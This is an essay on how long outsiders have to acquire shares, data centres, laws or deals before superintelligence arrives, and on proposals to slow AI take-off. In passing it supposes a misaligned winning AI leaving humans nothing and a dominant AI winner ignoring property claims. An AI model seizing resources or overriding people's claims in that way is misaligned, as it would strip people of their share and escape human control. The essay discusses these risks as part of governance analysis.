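Anthropic completed funding rounds in February and May 2026, which suggests that an investor it wanted could negotiate a stake in about three months. Buying a whole company takes longer. Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter in April 2022, tried to back out, and owned it by late October. Microsoft took 21 months to buy the games company Activision Blizzard, mainly because competition authorities in several countries investigated the deal. Nobody can buy all of Anthropic unless its founders agree, because they hold most of the votes.

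In 2024, Musk's xAI took 122 days to get its first 100,000 AI chips running in Memphis, but it started with an existing, empty factory. The first data centre at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, opened about 15 months after construction began. Chip factories take even longer to build. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in April 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024.

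Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and in February 2025 it released a model close to the best available. Anthropic started in early 2021 and matched OpenAI's best model in March 2024. Musk had a vast fortune and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so anyone else would probably need longer than two to three years to catch up. A newcomer today would also need far more computing power than either company did at the start.

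California's SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish their safety frameworks, entered into force about a year after it was introduced. The European Union's AI Act took 39 months, and most of its obligations applied only later. Legislatures can act faster, as the US Congress did in 2008 when it passed a $700 billion bank rescue two weeks after the Treasury proposed it. But Congress was giving more power to an existing department, which is easier than giving outsiders a permanent say over private companies.

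AI could shorten some of these times by drafting contracts or designing buildings, but it can't do much about time spent waiting for other people. If regulators deliberate for half of a 21-month acquisition, it would still take 10.5 months even if everything else were instantaneous. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence wouldn't necessarily speed this up much.

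### One month, one year and ten years

Suppose an outsider recognises AGI on the day it first exists, and the window stays open until superintelligence arrives. If the take-off lasts time *T*, a route that takes time *A* must start no later than *T* − *A* after AGI. The table gives the latest possible start for each route.

| Route | Time needed | One-month take-off | One-year take-off | Ten-year take-off |
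|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed shares | 1 business day | Almost the end | Almost the end | Almost the end |
| Stake in a funding round | About 3 months | 2 months before AGI | 9 months after | Nearly 10 years after |
| Data centre | 4–15 months | 3–14 months before | Between 3 months before and 8 months after | About 9 years after |
| Whole company | 6–21 months | 5–20 months before | Between 9 months before and 6 months after | 8–9 years after |
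| New developer | 2–3 years | 2–3 years before | 1–2 years before | 7–8 years after |
| New law | 12–39 months | 11–38 months before | Between 27 months before and the day of AGI | 7–9 years after |

In a one-month take-off, an outsider who started after AGI arrived would have time only to buy listed shares. A one-year take-off leaves time for a funding round, a quick acquisition or a data centre in an existing building, but a new law would have to be as quick as California's, and work on it would have to start the day AGI arrived. A ten-year take-off leaves time for every route, and usually for a second attempt if the first fails.

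These dates are too generous, because they assume perfect information and no interruption. Suppose that the developer keeps AGI secret for three months, and that a government takes control of the company halfway through the take-off. In the one-year case, the outsider then has only three months, from month 3 to month 6, which is barely enough for a funding round. In the one-month case, take-off has been over for two months by the time the outsider hears about AGI, so even listed shares have to be bought in advance. In the ten-year case, the outsider still has four years and nine months, longer than any route in the table takes.

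A purchase may also be completed too late to be useful. For example, the owner of a data centre that opens in the eleventh month of a one-year take-off has little to bargain with during the months when AI companies are shortest of computers.

People who want control can also try to influence who holds office. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, and that replacing one can take months or more. The United States inaugurates a president every four years, so a take-off that began at a random time would have a one-in-four chance of including an inauguration if it lasted a year, and a one-in-48 chance if it lasted a month. In a fast take-off, the people already in charge would make most of the decisions.

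### Why speed doesn't always favour early buyers

The faster the take-off, the more an outsider loses by waiting to buy AI stocks, since their prices might rise by orders of magnitude just before everyone's share of the world's wealth becomes fixed. But a fast take-off may also make those stocks less secure, because it is more likely to end before a second developer catches up, and a dominant winner could ignore its shareholders. *give ais a stake in the future*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that stock in a market that has grown a thousandfold is worth something only if today's laws, contracts and property rights survive.

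A faster take-off can make buying shares early either more or less valuable, as an example with invented numbers shows. In a ten-year take-off, suppose share prices double before AGI becomes visible, and there is a 90% chance that whoever controls the AI honours shareholders' claims. Someone who buys now expects to keep 0.9 of the stake. Someone who waits expects 0.45, because the same money buys half as many shares, so buying early gains 0.45. In a one-month take-off, suppose anyone who waits gets nothing. The gain from buying early then equals the probability that the claims are honoured, which is nearly twice the gain in the slow case if that probability is 80%, but less than a quarter of it if the probability is 10%.

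Spreading the money over several developers protects the buyer against backing a loser, but not against a winner that recognises nobody's shares. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *on owning galaxies* describes three cases, depending on the winning AI's goals. If the AI is misaligned, nobody gets anything. If it aims to serve humanity's interests, it might redistribute all wealth, and early buyers would gain little over others. If it follows its developer's specification, as today's models are meant to, property rights could survive. The commenter considers this last case a strong possibility, and it is the main one in which buying early pays off.

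A buyer who believes in a fast take-off therefore has reason to spend part of the money on making claims enforceable. Bostrom's proposal that host governments make commitments to foreign shareholders is one attempt at this. Such commitments are political, so they are among the slowest routes in the table and would have to come first.

### Deals that work only under uncertainty

Some ways to secure a share of the future are lost once people know who has won. For example, the United States and China might agree now that whoever wins will share with the other, because each would rather be sure of 20% of the future's resources than have a 20% chance of everything. After one of them has won, it has no selfish reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this as one reason not to leave every problem for a friendly superintelligence to solve. They agree that some work can wait, since there is little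 point in searching harder for new medicines by hand if AI will soon do it far better.

Rules can also become hard to change before superintelligence exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the previous major one has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A country that ignored those negotiations might find in the 2030s that the rules for dividing the solar system were already settled.

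Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines deals of this kind more closely and compares them to insurance, because nobody will insure a house against lightning after it has been struck. In its main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or with 1. Forethought assumes both value resources logarithmically, so going from 10 to 100 units is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. For each country, the gamble is then worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, or √(10,000 × 1), while an equal split would give each 5,000.

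The range of deals both sides would accept shrinks as it becomes clearer who will win. If the United States has probability *p* of winning, the gamble is worth 10,000^*p* units to it, so it will refuse any deal that gives it less.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Most China could get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,019 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 880 |
| 99.9% | 9,908 | 92 |

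An equal split stops being acceptable to the United States once its chance of winning passes about 92%. In a ten-year take-off, the odds might stay for years in the range where a generous deal is possible, but in a one-month take-off they could pass through that range between two rounds of talks.

The example depends on the assumption that the government values units logarithmically. A government that valued every unit equally would consider the gamble worth 5,000.5 units at even odds and would gain nothing from the deal. Governments probably care much more about avoiding ruin than about doubling a huge gain, but a leader who wanted to rule the world might not.

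Individuals and charities could make smaller deals. In one of Forethought's examples, Beth wants security and Bill would rather own as much as possible. Beth pays Bill if private buyers can acquire resources in space by 2060, and Bill pays Beth if they can't. A charity that works on AI could buy call options on AI companies, which pay off if the companies' shares rise above a set price, so that it has the most money when progress is fastest and its work is most urgent. People could also bet on moral questions and let an AI that both sides trust decide who was right.

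The law makes some of these deals difficult. If governments auction new resources, as they auctioned radio frequencies in the 1990s, both sides can set aside today's money for the winner to spend at the auction. If governments instead give every citizen a share of the stars, today's money may be worth little by comparison, and the two sides would have to promise part of a share they don't yet own. Courts in most common-law countries generally won't enforce such a promise.

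States have no court above them. Forethought suggests they could grow in step and monitor each other, as the superpowers did under nuclear arms treaties, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to punish cheating. Forethought is more hopeful than not that something would work. A reader of its summary of the argument, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, replied that powerful parties have often broken deals in the past. The objection is strong because the loser would need the deal most when the winner had least to fear from breaking it.

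Another argument for waiting is that people who trade away a share of the future today may not understand what they are giving up, and can't buy it back if nobody can earn money by working. In the 1990s the Russian government gave all citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most sold them almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became enormously rich. Forethought proposes tests of understanding, ways to cancel badly misjudged deals and a limit on how much anyone can trade away, perhaps 10% of their eventual claim. With these protections it favours allowing some early deals, and considers those between great powers the most promising but the hardest to achieve. The limit on trades is the most convincing protection because it works even if nobody can tell a wise deal from a foolish one.

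### Slowing take-off on purpose

Developers or governments could also lengthen the window by slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late November 2026), he proposed laws to enforce this. They would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new frontier model for their own AI research, and a government agency could extend that wait.

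annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a similar rule could work. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of the model. This starts the clock, and until time runs out, the company may use that version only for safety testing. The wait could start at 10 days and rise to 90.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of what different measures would achieve.

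| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout take-off, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment | About 2 weeks until AI does all AI research, about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run | 2–3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities |

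The estimate for the 60- to 90-day wait generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Postponing a training run achieves little because research continues during the wait, so the new model can start from better methods. Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate.

Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that pauses for six weeks can lose its lead even if the pause changes the date of superintelligence by no more than a few days. For outsiders, the pause slightly lowers the risk that Anthropic dominates alone but gives them almost no extra time to buy anything.

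In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach the level he fears. If all research stopped during each wait, six 14-day waits would add 84 days, and six 60-day waits would add almost a year. In practice, research would continue during the waits, so the delay would be shorter. Gould and Bostock estimate that 60-day waits would add about four months in total.

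Four extra months would extend a one-year take-off to 16 months. That would be long enough for even the slower of the two data centres, or for a law passed at California's speed with a little time to spare, but not for a purchase as slow as Microsoft's, let alone another AI Act. In a one-month take-off, a wait that companies obeyed could more than double the time available, but a company would also gain most from secretly breaking the rule at that speed.

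The AI Futures Project wants a far longer delay. In July 2026 it proposed putting off superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Another of its ideas is to let only AI trained at least nine months earlier help with AI research. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

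A delay until 2040 would leave time for every route in the table, but it wouldn't keep shares cheap, because investors who believed in the new date could bid up the price the day it was announced. Delay therefore helps people who want laws, treaties or seats on boards more than people who want to buy shares cheaply. Countries would also have to negotiate the agreement to delay before take-off had gone too far.

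### How the window could last for decades

All these calculations assume that the outcome is settled when superintelligence arrives. It might not be, because the people who invent a technology are often not the ones who profit from it. Manidis and Roberts (2026), in *The Commanding Heights*, point out that Gutenberg became insolvent and the men who made the great railway fortunes never built a locomotive. They expect each new frontier model to become a commodity within months. The lasting wealth would then go to whoever holds the scarce positions that AI depends on to be useful. If they are right, an outsider who missed Anthropic's offering has missed little, and many of the best investments may not exist yet.

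The small gap between the best models and free ones supports this view at today's pace. The view would be wrong if one developer kept its best AI for itself and pulled far ahead, since rivals couldn't study that AI to make and sell a copy. Even then, the essential tasks that Jones calls weak links could hold back the wider economy. As long as hospitals, mines and building sites needed people, those people could buy shares with their wages.

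Governments can still redistribute ownership through taxes after shares have become too expensive for newcomers to buy. If Anthropic became a hundred times as valuable as it was in November, 1% of it would cost about $1.5 trillion, more than almost any fund could pay. A government that took 1% of the shares as a tax would get the same fraction whatever the price. It could do this decades after newcomers were priced out, provided it could still make the owners obey.

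That condition becomes harder to meet as take-off gets faster. In ten years, a government could hold several elections, train officials to use AI and fix a tax that owners had learned to avoid. In one month, it would have to rely on the laws and officials it already had, and perhaps on AI supplied by the company it was trying to tax.
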